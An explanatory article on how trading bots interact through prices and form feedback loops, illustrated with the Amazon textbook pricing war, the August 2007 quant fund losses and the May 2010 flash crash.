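# How interacting trading bots could become coupled, drift together and act as a collective

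## How trading bots affect one another through prices

A trading bot is a program that chooses and sends buy and sell orders without a person approving each one. Banks, hedge funds and specialist trading firms run these bots on most large exchanges. Rival firms' bots rarely exchange messages, but they affect one another through prices, because each bot's orders move the prices that other bots act on. A bot can therefore end up reacting to other bots' reactions, and sometimes to the delayed effects of its own trades.

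Economists, physicists and computer scientists have studied what can happen when trading bots affect one another through prices. The bots can push a price far from what the asset is worth. If they learn from market data, they can also gradually change their own rules in the same direction. As a group, they may then behave in ways that none of them does when trading alone. It is often hard to establish whether this has happened in a particular case, because bots that have no effect on one another will also move together if they all trade on the same news.

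### Order books and price impact

Most exchanges on which bots trade keep a limit order book, a list of every offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted or withdrawn. *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010) reports that more than half of the world's financial markets use one. The bid is the highest price that any waiting buyer offers, the ask is the lowest that any waiting seller will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. The mid price is halfway between the bid and the ask, and researchers usually take it as "the price" at a given moment. A trader can add an offer to the book and wait (a limit order) or trade at once against offers already there (a market order).

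Gould and colleagues give an example of an order book with the bid at $1.50 and the ask at $1.53. Buyers have posted orders for two lots at $1.50, one at $1.49 and some more at $1.48, where a lot is the smallest amount the exchange will trade. If someone sells four lots at once, the sale fills all the orders at $1.50 and $1.49 and part of those at $1.48, so the bid falls to $1.48 and the mid price drops from $1.515 to $1.505. An order can also move the price without a trade. If a buyer had instead posted a limit order at $1.51, that would have become the new bid, and the mid price would have risen to $1.52.

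Price impact is how far an order of a given size moves the price. It depends on liquidity, the amount that traders can buy or sell at once without moving the price much. Stock markets have less liquidity than their heavy trading suggests. Bouchaud (2010), in *The endogenous dynamics of markets*, estimated that for a large US company the offers in the order book at any instant add up to about 1% of a day's trading, or a hundred-thousandth of the company's market value. By that estimate, a fund that wants to buy 1% of the company needs about a thousand separate trades.

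Market makers supply much of the liquidity. A market maker offers to buy and to sell an asset at the same time and earns the difference between the two prices. It can lose money if the other side of a trade knows something it doesn't, or if it builds up an inventory that loses value before it can sell. (Inventory is the stock of the asset it holds, and is negative if it has sold more than it held and must buy the difference back.) Market makers therefore adjust their offers constantly, and bots now make most of these adjustments.

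Trades move prices partly by using up the waiting offers and partly because other traders react to them. Electronic trading is anonymous, so nobody can tell whether a given purchase comes from someone with good information. Bouchaud argues that other traders therefore shift their prices a little in the direction of every trade, in case it was informed. On average, one trade moves the mid price by about 0.3 of the spread. Since traders can't tell informed trades from uninformed ones, they have to react to both in the same way on average, so uninformed trades move prices too. Bouchaud argues that this rules out an older view, which he quotes from the economist Joel Hasbrouck, that orders only forecast prices because informed traders buy before a rise that was coming anyway. If that were the full explanation, a bot trading on no information would have no lasting effect on prices, and the link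 between bots would be weak.

Whether bots have pushed a price off course is usually judged against the asset's fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth based on its expected future payments, such as a share's dividends. Nobody observes this value directly. The economist Fischer Black was willing to call a market efficient if its prices were within a factor of two of fundamental value, and Bouchaud tends to agree that the uncertainty is about that large. A share's price could therefore drift 20% because of how bots react to each other, and no valuation model could prove it.

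### How one bot's order reaches another

The physical path from bot to bot is short. Maciejewski (2026), in *Packets, Transactions and Queues*, studied more than a year of data on one heavily traded futures contract at CME, the Chicago exchange operator. An incoming order reaches the matching engine, the exchange's computer that pairs buyers with sellers. The exchange's publisher then sends out the resulting change to the order book in a data packet, at most about once every 7.5 microseconds (millionths of a second). A trading system decodes the packet and updates its own copy of the order book. In the faster of two set-ups that Maciejewski measured, the median update took about one microsecond. A strategy program uses this copy to work out its next order, which goes to the same matching engine.

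Maciejewski found that the traffic comes in tight bursts, with the engine often processing consecutive transactions within a fraction of a microsecond. Even the fast receiver needed longer than that to update its book, so the second of two such orders can hardly be a reply to the first. Both are more likely replies to something slightly earlier, and the bursts look like bots racing to respond to a trade. Maciejewski leaves the cause open. The timing shows that the path is fast enough for bots to act and react thousands of times within a second, if their rules lead them to.

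### Coupling, common drivers and drift

In their model of two market makers, Clack, Court and Zaparanuks (2014) call one part of a market coupled to another if the second part's behaviour influences the first's. They write these influences as equations in which each quantity at one time step is a function of something at the previous step. Coupling is one-way if one bot's next order depends on a rival's last order but the rival's orders don't depend on the first bot's. It is mutual if each bot's next order depends on the other's last one. A coupling is static if it persists at constant strength and dynamic if it comes and goes or varies in strength. A bot that copies every trade of another is statically coupled to it. A bot that reacts only when the price has fallen 2% within a minute is dynamically coupled to whoever is selling, and records from months of calm trading might contain no trace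 of the connection. Clack and colleagues consider dynamic coupling more dangerous for roughly this reason.

A chain of couplings that leads back to where it started forms a feedback loop. Suppose some bots sell shares whenever a stock index falls. Their sales lower the prices of individual shares. Because the index is an average of those prices, it falls again, and the bots sell more. This can happen without any bot detecting the others.

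A common driver is an outside signal, such as a news item, that moves several bots alike without any of them affecting the others. If a hundred bots all sell on a bad inflation figure, they will look coordinated, but each would have sold even if the others were switched off. *Endogenous Risk* (Danielsson and Shin, 2002) sets two conditions for feedback, which are that people react to their environment and that their actions also affect it. A common driver lacks the second. The paper compares roulette, where a player can study past spins but his bets don't change the wheel, with poker, where the outcome depends on what the other players do. In real markets, common drivers and feedback usually occur together, with news setting off the first sales and feedback causing the rest.

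In *The Future of Computer Trading in the Financial Markets*, a working paper for the British government's Foresight programme, Cliff, O'Hara and colleagues found no direct evidence that high-frequency trading had increased volatility, the size of price swings. But they identified self-reinforcing feedback loops as a key way in which computer trading could cause serious instability under specific circumstances, even if every program involved was designed with good intentions.

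Both prices and strategies can drift in such a loop. Price drift is a sustained movement of the price away from fundamental value, caused by the bots' reactions to one another. Strategy drift is a gradual change in the bots' decision rules through learning, retraining or selection (such as a firm switching off programs that lose money), based on prices the bots helped to make. Either can occur without the other. The traders in Clack and colleagues' equations follow fixed rules throughout, yet the price can still swing wildly. Learning bots could all settle on the same rule during a quiet year in which the price stayed close to fundamental value. Resetting the price undoes price drift, at least temporarily, but does not reverse changes in the bots' rules.

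### Feedback without synchronisation

*Phase Synchronization of Coupled Oscillators* (Piccardi, 2025) defines synchronisation as the adjustment of rhythms through weak interaction. For trading bots, this means a stable timing relation between their actions, even if they don't act at the same time. In 1665 Christiaan Huygens saw two pendulum clocks on his workshop wall fall into a common rhythm, swinging at the same frequency but in exactly opposite directions (Dilão, 2008, *On the problem of synchronization of identical dynamical systems*). Two bots that always trade in strict alternation are synchronised in the same way.

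Feedback and synchronisation are easily confused, as the example of London's Millennium Bridge shows. The bridge began to sway violently on its opening day in June 2000, and Danielsson and Shin used it as their model of a market crisis. In their account, the bridge moves, everyone on it adjusts their stance at the same moment, their combined push moves the bridge further, and soon the crowd is walking in step. In tests after the closure, the bridge's engineers found that sway grew only slightly up to 156 walkers and rose sharply with ten more.

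The threshold was real, but the explanation that walkers fell into step has not held up well. Belykh, Bocian and colleagues (2021), in *Emergence of the London Millennium Bridge instability without synchronisation*, reviewed reports on almost 30 swaying bridges and found little evidence that walkers had synchronised their steps. Their explanation is that walkers with unrelated steps, each just trying to keep their balance, push on average in the direction the bridge is already moving. Each walker cancels a bit of the bridge's natural damping, the friction that makes a sway die away. If the bridge has damping c and each walker removes an amount s, then N walkers leave c − Ns. Once N passes c/s, the damping is negative and the sway grows exponentially. If people do start walking in step, they do so afterwards, as a result of the sway.

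In markets, this means a group of bots can be unstable even if no two of them trade at the same time or at the same pace, so looking for simultaneous trades would miss the instability.

### Loop gain

The same sort of threshold appears in simple arithmetic. A hypothetical bot buys when the price rises, and its buying adds 0.09 of further rise for each unit of rise it reacts to. If an outside event lifts the price by $1, the bot's purchases add 9 cents, its reaction to those 9 cents adds a little under 1 cent, and the total rise settles at about $1.10.

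Now put ten such bots in one market. Every bot reacts to the full price move, including the part that the others caused, so $1 of rise produces 90 cents more in the next round, then 81 cents, then 73. The size of the move that a loop sends back for each unit that enters it is the loop gain, written g, and here g = 10 × 0.09 = 0.9. The total move T from a $1 shock is

T = 1 + g + g² + g³ + …

Multiplying both sides by g gives gT = g + g² + g³ + …, which is the same series without its first term. Subtracting leaves T − gT = 1, and so

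T = 1/(1 − g).

With g = 0.9 the total is $10. The derivation works only if the later terms shrink towards zero, which requires g below 1. At g = 1 every round returns the full dollar, and above 1 each round is bigger than the last.

| Bots | Loop gain | Final price move after a $1 shock |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | $1.10 |
| 5 | 0.45 | $1.82 |
| 10 | 0.90 | $10 |
| 11 | 0.99 | $100 |
| 12 | 1.08 | no limit |

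If the bots' effects simply added up, ten bots would contribute ten times the 10 cents or so that one contributes, for a final move of about $2. The other $8 comes from bots reacting to one another. The next jump is uncomfortably hard to predict from the earlier rows of the table. The eleventh bot is identical to the first and just as harmless when tested alone, but adding it takes the final move from $10 to $100.

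The example assumes equal bots and constant price impact, but neither holds in real markets. Bouchaud reports that impact grows less than proportionally with order size and fades over time, both of which would tend to weaken later rounds. Purchases also tend to attract new sell offers, and a bot that sells when the price rises reduces the loop gain. Two such bots, each as strong as one of the buyers, would bring the twelve-bot market's gain back to 0.9. Other effects increase the gain. When a shock causes larger price swings, market makers widen their spreads, so each trade moves the price further and the gain of every loop in that market rises.

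*Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets* (Filimonov and Sornette, 2012) estimated the branching ratio n, the average number of further price changes that one price change directly triggers. When n is below 1, one outside event leads on average to n + n² + n³ + … = n/(1 − n) further price changes, so the share of all price changes that the market generates itself is n. For futures on the S&P 500 share index, the paper estimated this share at about 30% in 1998 and above 70% from 2007 on. *Cross-product Modelling in Continuous Intraday Electricity Markets via Hawkes Processes* (2026) attributes almost all order flow in electricity trading to the market's response to its own past, which puts that market close to n = 1, the point where shocks stop dying out.

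These estimates may be too high. The method attributes any clustering of price changes beyond an assumed background rate to triggering, so if outside news arrives faster and the background rate does not allow for it, the extra price changes are counted as feedback. Filimonov and Sornette themselves showed in 2015 that this and several other flaws could produce falsely high values. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, later found a further problem in US share data. The standard quote feed combines more than a dozen exchanges whose updates arrive with different delays, so a single price move is often recorded as two changes less than a millisecond apart, and the model counts the second as a response to the first. In the eight stocks Lee studied, about half of the recorded changes in the best quotes were momentary states of this kind or brief gaps after a trade. The raw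 records showed about three times as much apparent triggering within one second as the cleaned ones.

Clustering remained after the cleaning, at delays of roughly 10 milliseconds to 30 seconds. Some of the activity in these prices is therefore probably self-generated, but how much is uncertain. A branching ratio also counts price changes from all traders, including people, so it cannot identify a loop among particular bots. Such a loop is easier to identify in a case small enough that every step is visible.

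### The $23.7 million textbook

In April 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook by Peter Lawrence. Fifteen used copies were on offer from $35.54. Two sellers, profnath and bordeebook, each offered a new copy, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) reports that both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million the next day, and that Eisen then began to follow the page.

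Once a day profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. These ratios stayed constant to several decimal places. Each round multiplied bordeebook's price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so both prices rose by almost 27% a day and doubled about every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked on 18 April at $23,698,655.93. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) says that profnath then noticed. On 19 April profnath's price was down to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. At 27% a day, a climb from $134.97 back to the peak would take 51 days.

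Neither rule produces any drift alone. If a rival's price stays at $100, profnath's bot settles at $99.83 and bordeebook's at $127.06. Two bots with profnath's rule would undercut each other slowly, lowering prices by about a third of a percent per round. The climb needed two sellers using, in Eisen's words, "factors whose products were greater than 1". That product is the loop gain. A $1 rise in bordeebook's price led to a $1.27 rise one round later, and because the gain was above 1, prices would keep climbing until a person noticed and intervened.

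The coupling was mutual and static, since each bot multiplied the other's price by the same number every day. The bots were synchronised in that they took turns changing their prices. The prices drifted enormously, but the strategies did not drift at all, as far as anyone could observe from outside. A common driver is implausible because news about fly genetics would not raise a price by the same 27% day after day. We can only guess why the sellers chose these rules. Eisen supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be just barely the cheapest. He supposed that bordeebook had no copy, relied on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer, and charged enough to cover buying profnath's copy if an order came in.

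These programs were pricing bots, though, which post asking prices in a shop and send no orders to buy or sell. They read each other's prices directly, with no order book in between and no price impact to weaken the signal. Nothing in Eisen's account suggests that anyone bought a copy at these prices, and neither seller needed a buyer or any money to raise its price another 27%. The used copies at $35.54 affected neither rule. On an exchange, the owner of a used copy could have sold it to whoever was bidding in the millions, and a trading bot that kept buying would have spent its firm's money at every step.

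## August 2007: funds with similar portfolios fall together

Unlike the two bookselling bots, the computer-driven share funds that lost heavily in August 2007 traded large sums of money, much of it borrowed, and a loss could force them to sell. As far as anyone knows, they could not see one another's holdings or orders. The leading explanation is that they owned many of the same shares, so when one sold, the others lost money and had to sell too.

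These were long-short funds, which buy shares they expect to do well (long positions) and sell short those they expect to do badly. Selling short means selling borrowed shares and buying them back later, which makes money if the price falls. A market-neutral fund keeps the two halves equal, so when the whole market moves, gains on one half roughly offset losses on the other. In *When Everyone Runs for the Exit*, Pedersen (2009) describes the quantitative funds, or "quants", as using programs that picked the trades and sent out hundreds of orders every few seconds, with people overseeing them. These programs were close to trading bots, although people probably made many of the decisions to shrink a whole portfolio.

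### The week of 6 August

Mortgage investments had been losing money since early summer, but few people expected this to affect market-neutral share funds. *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (Khandani and Lo, 2007) collects press reports of fund losses that August. One of Renaissance Technologies' main funds was down 8.7% for the month, one at Highbridge was down 18%, and a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week. Goldman's finance chief described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

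Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' records, so they simulated a simple strategy on public prices. Their contrarian rule buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners short. The amount it holds of share i is

w = −(r − m)/N,

where r is the share's return the day before, m is the average return of all the shares, and N is the number of shares. The rule makes money when yesterday's moves partly reverse and loses when they continue. A large sale spread over several days keeps pushing the same prices the same way, so the rule's losses can reveal it. Khandani and Lo applied the rule to US shares from 1995 to August 2007, about 3,700 of them in the final year. They ignored trading costs, which makes the profits unrealistic but matters less for spotting an abnormal week.

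| August 2007 | S&P 500 index | Contrarian rule | Same rule with 8:1 borrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 6 | +2.42% | +0.50% | +2.01% |
| Tuesday 7 | +0.62% | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | +1.44% | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.95% | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 | +0.04% | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The three-day loss was 7.6 times the standard deviation of the rule's daily returns in 2006, and Friday's gain was 11.4 times. Over the whole week the rule lost only 0.43%, so weekly figures would not have looked unusual. The last column is closer to what a fund would have experienced. A ratio of 8:1 means that the long and short positions together come to eight times the fund's own money. At that ratio, a manager who closed every position on Thursday evening would have lost about a quarter of the fund in three days and missed the recovery.

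The losses also varied with company size. Among the smallest tenth of companies, the rule made money on all three bad days. It did worst among mid-sized companies, losing more than 9% over the three days in one size group. Khandani and Lo point out that quant funds would mostly have traded these companies, since the largest offered them little profit and the smallest were too hard to trade in bulk.

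### From one fund's sales to another's

Suppose fund A has lost money on mortgage bonds and needs cash. The bonds are hard to sell, so it closes its share portfolio instead, selling its long positions and buying back its shorts. This pushes down the prices of the shares it sells and pushes up the prices of those it buys. Fund B has many of the same positions, so it loses money on both its longs and its shorts, though it has not traded and may not know A exists. The loss reduces B's capital, which takes it over its lender's borrowing limit or its own risk limit, so B has to close positions too. Its trades push the same prices further in the same direction. That hurts funds C and D, and also A if it has not finished closing its positions.

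Funds with similar portfolios can fall together whether or not their strategy is sensible. Khandani and Lo imagine several large funds that buy every share with an odd identification number and short every share with an even one. If one fund closes its portfolio in a hurry, they all lose money.

Borrowing determines how much a fund must trade after a loss. Take a fund with $100 of its own money that is at its 8:1 limit, holding $400 of shares long and $400 short. If prices move 1% against it on both sides, it loses $8. The remaining $92 supports positions of 8 × 92 = $736, but the fund still holds $800, so it must close $64 worth. At 4:1, the same price move costs $4, and the fund must close only $16. Doubling the borrowing ratio quadruples the forced trading, because the fund loses twice as much and must cut twice as much for each dollar lost.

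Now suppose all the similar funds together have $10 billion of their own and are at their leverage limit of 8:1, and that closing $8 billion of positions moves prices 1% against them. A 1% move then makes them close $6.4 billion, which moves prices a further 0.8%, so the loop gain is 0.8.

| Borrowing limit | Positions closed after a 1% move | Loop gain | Final move after a 1% shock |
|---|---|---|---|
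| 2:1 | $0.4 billion | 0.05 | 1.05% |
| 4:1 | $1.6 billion | 0.20 | 1.25% |
| 8:1 | $6.4 billion | 0.80 | 5% |
| 10:1 | $10 billion | 1.25 | no limit |

The dollar amounts are invented, and the table overstates the later rounds because each loss leaves the funds with less money and smaller positions to close. The range of ratios is realistic, though, since Khandani and Lo (2011), in a second paper with the same main title, report that ratios from 4:1 to 10:1 were quite common among these funds.

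This coupling is dynamic because a fund well inside its limits does not have to sell after a small loss. The coupling can also strengthen while the loop is running. Pedersen notes that when prices swing widely, lenders ask for more collateral, which lowers the ratio a fund can keep, and funds that follow their own risk models reduce their positions.

Market makers may have made the crisis worse by withdrawing. Khandani and Lo simulated a trader who buys the biggest losers of the past five minutes and sells the biggest winners, which is roughly what a market maker does. This trader made money in July, lost money in the week of 6 August, and then earned more than usual for two weeks. They infer that real firms trading this way took losses and withdrew, leaving those who stayed to charge more. However, their measure of price impact was already high in late July and didn't jump again until 10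 August, when the losses were over, so some of the withdrawal was probably a result of the crisis and came too late to deepen it.

### What the rebound shows

Most of the price moves reversed within days, as one would expect if the sellers needed cash. Prices recover from such sales once other traders realise that they were not based on information, whereas price changes caused by news about the companies should have lasted. News is also an unlikely cause because it would have had to be bad for the many shares the funds owned and good for the many they had shorted, three days in a row.

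Pedersen followed a similar portfolio of large US companies minute by minute. It fell in 90% of the ten-minute intervals on 7 August and rose in 75% of them on 10 August. A seller working through a long list of orders could easily produce such steady movement, which doesn't occur when prices respond to news as it arrives.

The rebound is weaker evidence of a loop. If one very large fund had sold for three days and then stopped, while the other funds kept their positions, prices could have fallen and recovered in much the same way. The best evidence that many funds sold comes from estimates by prime brokers, the banks that lend to hedge funds. According to Pedersen, quants held about $300–400 billion of long and short positions in shares by mid-2007, and some brokers estimated that quants cut the total by roughly half. One or two sellers could hardly account for that. The losses also spread.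 Khandani and Lo found that portfolios of cheap shares were already falling on 2 and 3 August, while portfolios of recent winners held up until the 8th and then dropped sharply.

Some of these sales may have been voluntary. Pedersen gives an example with two traders that each own 8 shares priced at $116, in a market where every share sold lowers the price by $1. If the first has to sell everything and the second does nothing, the price falls to $108. If the second expects this and sells too, the price falls to $100. The second trader then buys back its 8 shares, which raises the price to $108. It sold at an average of $108 and bought back at an average of $104, so it gains $4 a share, while the first trader gets $4 a share less than if it had sold alone. This also produces a fall and a partial recovery, so we can't tell from the price path how many funds had to sell and how many sold because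 they expected others to.

### Other explanations

Khandani and Lo describe their conclusions as "indirect, tentative, and speculative". In 2007 they wrote that some people in the industry already knew what had happened. By 2011 they had come to doubt that even those directly involved understood the wider situation. (About 200 quants did meet at Merrill Lynch's headquarters on the evening of 8 August, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Blow-Up* (2007), so prices may not have been their only source of information by then.)

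Khandani and Lo used records of individual trades to infer a short burst of selling on 1 August, from 10:45 to 11:30 a.m., and a longer one on 6 August, from the opening until 1 p.m. The records don't identify the sellers. A bank or a fund with many strategies may have sold shares to cover losses on mortgage investments. Or several quant managers may each have decided to borrow less in a worrying month, without realising how many others held the same shares. In that case, nobody was forced to sell at first. Bad news from the credit markets would have been the common driver that started the selling, and the loop would then have kept it going.

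Common drivers probably explain much of July's losses as well. As Pedersen recounts, the credit squeeze made it harder for buyout firms to borrow, so investors sold the shares of companies that had looked like takeover targets. These were the kind of cheap companies that quants also liked. Cheap companies also tended to have more debt, so they suffered more as credit became expensive. Funds holding their shares would have lost money together even if no fund had sold a share.

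*Rising volatility* is another possible cause of the losses. *The Nature of Alpha* (2011) argues that it contributed, because strategies that bet on prices moving back together lose money when volatility rises, but accepts that the actual cause was a liquidity squeeze among crowded funds. The VIX, an index of the volatility that options traders expect, fell slightly on 7 and 8 August and jumped only on the 9th. Rising volatility may therefore have added to the losses on the 9th, but it does not explain those on the 7th.

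Quants can also lose together because other investors are selling. *Quant Bust 2020* (2020) attributes a later round of losses to investors without short positions, who sold index funds and futures on a large scale. This explanation fits the start of the 2007 episode poorly, because such selling should have pulled the S&P 500 down, but the index rose on both 7 and 8 August.

### Had the strategies grown alike?

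The funds could have ended up with similar portfolios without copying one another. Khandani and Lo note that quants found the same patterns because they tested their ideas on the same historical data, and that many used the same few commercial risk models. Pedersen observes that in the standard textbook model, investors who independently analyse the same data all choose the same portfolio.

It is harder to show that the funds became more alike over time. Gualdi, Cimini and colleagues (2016), in *Statistically validated network of portfolio overlaps and systemic risk*, used the quarterly lists of holdings that large US investors had to file from 1999 to 2013. For each pair of investors, they compared the number of stocks held in common with the number expected by chance, given how many stocks each investor owned and how widely held each stock was. The average number of unusually strong overlaps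 per investor rose from 2004 and peaked shortly before prices fell in the financial crisis. Among hedge funds, however, the average stayed about the same, even though many more of them appeared in the network after 2004, so there is little sign that they were becoming more alike. Even this is uncertain, because the filings leave out short positions, which are half of a market-neutral portfolio, and show holdings only at the end of each quarter.

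The amount that funds borrowed is the better candidate for strategy drift. Before trading costs, Khandani and Lo's contrarian rule earned 0.57% a day in 1998 and only 0.15% in 2006. A fund with 2:1 leverage in 1998 would have needed almost 8:1 in 2006 to earn the same return. Part of the decline came from the funds themselves, since buying losers and selling winners shrinks the price reversals that the strategy depends on. Managers who then borrowed more were changing their rules in response to prices they had helped to set. Selection also favored borrowing more, because a manager who refused would have reported lower returns and risked losing clients. However, calmer markets and smaller minimum price steps also reduced profits. Khandani and Lo calculated the leverage ratios from returns, without seeing what any fund had actually borrowed.

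They support this account by comparing 2007 with August 1998, when Russia defaulted on its debt and the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed. They report that the contrarian rule showed no sign of stress then, perhaps because fewer funds used such strategies and those funds borrowed less. Their daily figures are less clear-cut, since the rule lost 1.62% on 31 August 1998 and gained 6.59% the next day, a smaller fall than in 2007 followed by a slightly larger rebound.

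## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell and recovered within 36 minutes. Trade records from August 2007 had not shown who was selling, but this time economists working with a regulator could see which accounts bought and sold in the market where the fall began. They could check what the fastest bots did second by second, and whether the bots had behaved differently in the days before.

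That market was for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. The buyer of one contract gains $50 for each point the index rises, and the seller loses the same amount. In early May 2010 a contract covered about $55,000 worth of shares. Investors use E-minis to bet on the whole share market or to insure against a fall, and news often moves the E-mini's price before it moves share prices. E-minis trade only on CME's electronic order book.

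### Thirty-six minutes

The official account is the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written by staff of the CFTC, the futures regulator, and the SEC, the regulator for shares. Prices were already swinging widely that day when, at 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. People chose the total and the program sent the orders, so it counts as a trading bot. The program aimed to sell 9% of the volume traded over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

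In a 2011 draft of their study of the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues report that the E-mini fell 5.1%, from 1,127.75 points at 2:32 to 1,070 at 2:45:27. Within about a second it dropped to 1,056, for a total fall of 6.4%. By then, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained in the order book, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

CME's safeguard limited how far the next trade could fall below a reference level. The limit was 6 points, and the next trade would have been 6.5 points below that level, so at 2:45:28 the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. Traders could still send, change or cancel orders, but no order could execute. CME then reopened the market with the same kind of auction it holds each morning. The first price was 1,056.75. Five seconds later the price began to rise steadily, and by 3:06 the E-mini was back at 1,123.75.

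The five-second pause may have caused the recovery, because a feedback loop that runs through trades stops when trading stops, and five seconds gives bots ample time to place bids. But the price had also fallen far enough to attract bargain hunters, and one episode is not enough to separate the two effects.

### Who bought and who sold

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues sorted more than 15,000 trading accounts by how they traded. They first picked out the accounts that traded throughout the day but never held a large position. To qualify, an account had to trade at least ten contracts on one of the three previous days and end those days with a position averaging no more than 5% of its volume. Its holdings during the day also had to stay very close to its end-of-day position. They labelled the 16 qualifying accounts with the most trades "high-frequency traders" and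 the rest "market makers". A later study of order messages found that accounts picked out this way acted within milliseconds, so they were almost certainly bots.

Accounts that ended the day with a large net purchase or sale were classed as "fundamental" buyers or sellers, and were probably investors with longer horizons. Most of the remaining volume came from "opportunistic" traders, a mixed group that included firms trading on price gaps between markets. These net purchases are calculated from each group's trades, as given in the 2014 draft by Kirilenko and colleagues.

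| Net contracts bought | Fall, 2:32–2:45 | Recovery, 2:45–3:08 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental sellers | −83,599 | −110,177 |
| Fundamental buyers | +49,665 | +110,369 |
| Opportunistic traders | +31,446 | +3,909 |

After the price turned, the selling continued at about three-quarters of its earlier pace, but the long-term buyers now took all of it. During the fall, they had left about 34,000 contracts for other traders to take. The opportunistic traders took most of these, while the high-frequency traders, market makers and small traders together took only about 2,500.

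The fast bots' 16 accounts together never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days studied, and the market makers' limit was about 1,500. A sale of 75,000 contracts was far more than they could absorb.

### Hot potato

In the first ten minutes of the fall, the high-frequency traders bought about 3,000 more contracts than they sold. They then began to sell, accepting whatever bids were in the order book. Many of those bids came from other high-frequency traders, which soon held too many contracts and sold in turn. Kirilenko and colleagues called this the "hot potato" effect.

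This pattern was strongest just before the pause. Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, the 16 accounts traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, yet their combined position changed by only about 200. They traded roughly 1,900 contracts a second, whereas all traders together had averaged about 99 a second on the three previous days.

This is mutual coupling between bots. It is dynamic because a bot with room in its inventory doesn't need to pass a contract on. The totals don't show whether the bots also fell into a regular rhythm, but Clack and colleagues later modelled how two market makers could fall into one.

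The bots did not need new rules to behave this way either. For each second, Kirilenko and colleagues compared the change in the high-frequency traders' holdings with the price change in that second and in each of the 20 before it. On 3–5 May, these traders bought about 32 more contracts in a second when the price rose by one tick (a quarter of a point, the smallest step) than when it stayed still. During the fall the relationship was almost the same, with only one of the 21 price effects significantly different. The market makers' pattern did change. A moderate change in the high-frequency traders' pattern could have gone unnoticed, though, because the fall lasted only 808 seconds and their equation explains about 2% of the second-to-second variation in holdings.

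The 2014 draft describes an ordinary practice among fast traders that can make a price fall worse. Suppose buyers are bidding for only 100 more contracts at 1,000.00, and selling continues. A fast bot sells 100 contracts to them, which uses up the bids, and immediately bids for 100 at 999.75. If someone sells to it at that price, it makes a quarter of a point on each contract, or $1,250 in total. On a calm day the price would probably have moved a few milliseconds later anyway. Slower market makers lose money because their bids are filled just before the price drops. They protect themselves by holding less, which leaves fewer bids in the book when a large seller arrives.

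The trade records fit this account. On 3–5 May the high-frequency traders made 34% of all purchases that accepted a waiting offer, but they bought 58% of the last 100 contracts traded this way before the price rose. On 6 May these shares fell to 27% and 39%, as opportunistic traders made more of these purchases.

### A seller that followed the volume

The sell program reacted to trading volume, and every contract that the other bots traded with one another added to that volume. The program did not react to prices, so its own price impact could not make it sell faster.

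Figures from CME Group give E-mini volume in five-minute blocks. At 9% of that volume, the program's pace would have changed like this:

| Period | Total contracts per minute | Program's sales per minute | Time to sell 75,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, 3–5 May | 5,900 | 530 | 2 hours 21 minutes |
| 6 May, 2:30–2:35 | 14,800 | 1,330 | 56 minutes |
| 2:35–2:40 | 32,300 | 2,910 | 26 minutes |
| 2:40–2:45 | 49,500 | 4,460 | 17 minutes |
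| 2:45–2:50 | 55,200 | 4,970 | 15 minutes |

By this calculation, the program would have sold about 41,000 contracts by 2:45. The staff report gives about 35,000. A lower number makes sense because the program based its selling on the previous minute's volume while volume was rising.

The loop can be written as an equation. Let V be the volume in a given minute and B the part of it that has nothing to do with the program. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to k contracts of trading, counting its own sale and each later time that bots pass the contract on. The program sells 0.09 times the previous minute's volume, so

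V(now) = B + 0.09k × V(a minute ago).

The loop gain, measured here in volume instead of price, is 0.09k. If each contract changes hands five times, the gain is 0.45 and volume settles at 1.8 times B. If each changes hands ten times, the gain is 0.9 and volume settles at 10 times B. Above about eleven changes of hands, the gain exceeds 1, and both the volume and the program's sales keep growing until the program has sold all 75,000 contracts.

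The value of k can't be worked out from the day's totals. The 2014 draft notes that volume during the crash was about 14 times the size of the sell program, and takes this as a sign of how many trades a market needs to absorb a large order. But if a seller keeps to 9% of trading volume, total volume will always be about eleven times its own, whether it caused the other trades or merely followed them.

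The best-documented burst of hot-potato trading came too late to speed up the program's selling much before the low. At 9% of volume, those 27,000 contracts let the program sell about 2,400 more, but mostly over the following minute, when trading had paused or the price was already rising. If the loop deepened the fall, it did so mainly through the growth in volume before 2:45, and it is much less clear how much of that growth came from bots passing contracts to one another.

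### What caused it?

The staff report begins its account with the sell program, which started as the steep fall began and produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position that year. The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous twelve months, using both people and programs that took account of price and time. That time, selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours. This suggests that the pace of the 6 May sale did more damage than its size.

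Still, the program's 35,000 contracts were less than half of the 83,599 that fundamental sellers sold on balance during the fall. Some of the other sellers were probably reacting to the news from Europe, and the E-mini finished the day 3% down even after its rebound. The market-data company Nanex also objected that the program only posted offers and waited for buyers, and never accepted a waiting bid. But Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen, who studied the program's own trades, found that half its orders were market orders, which execute at once.

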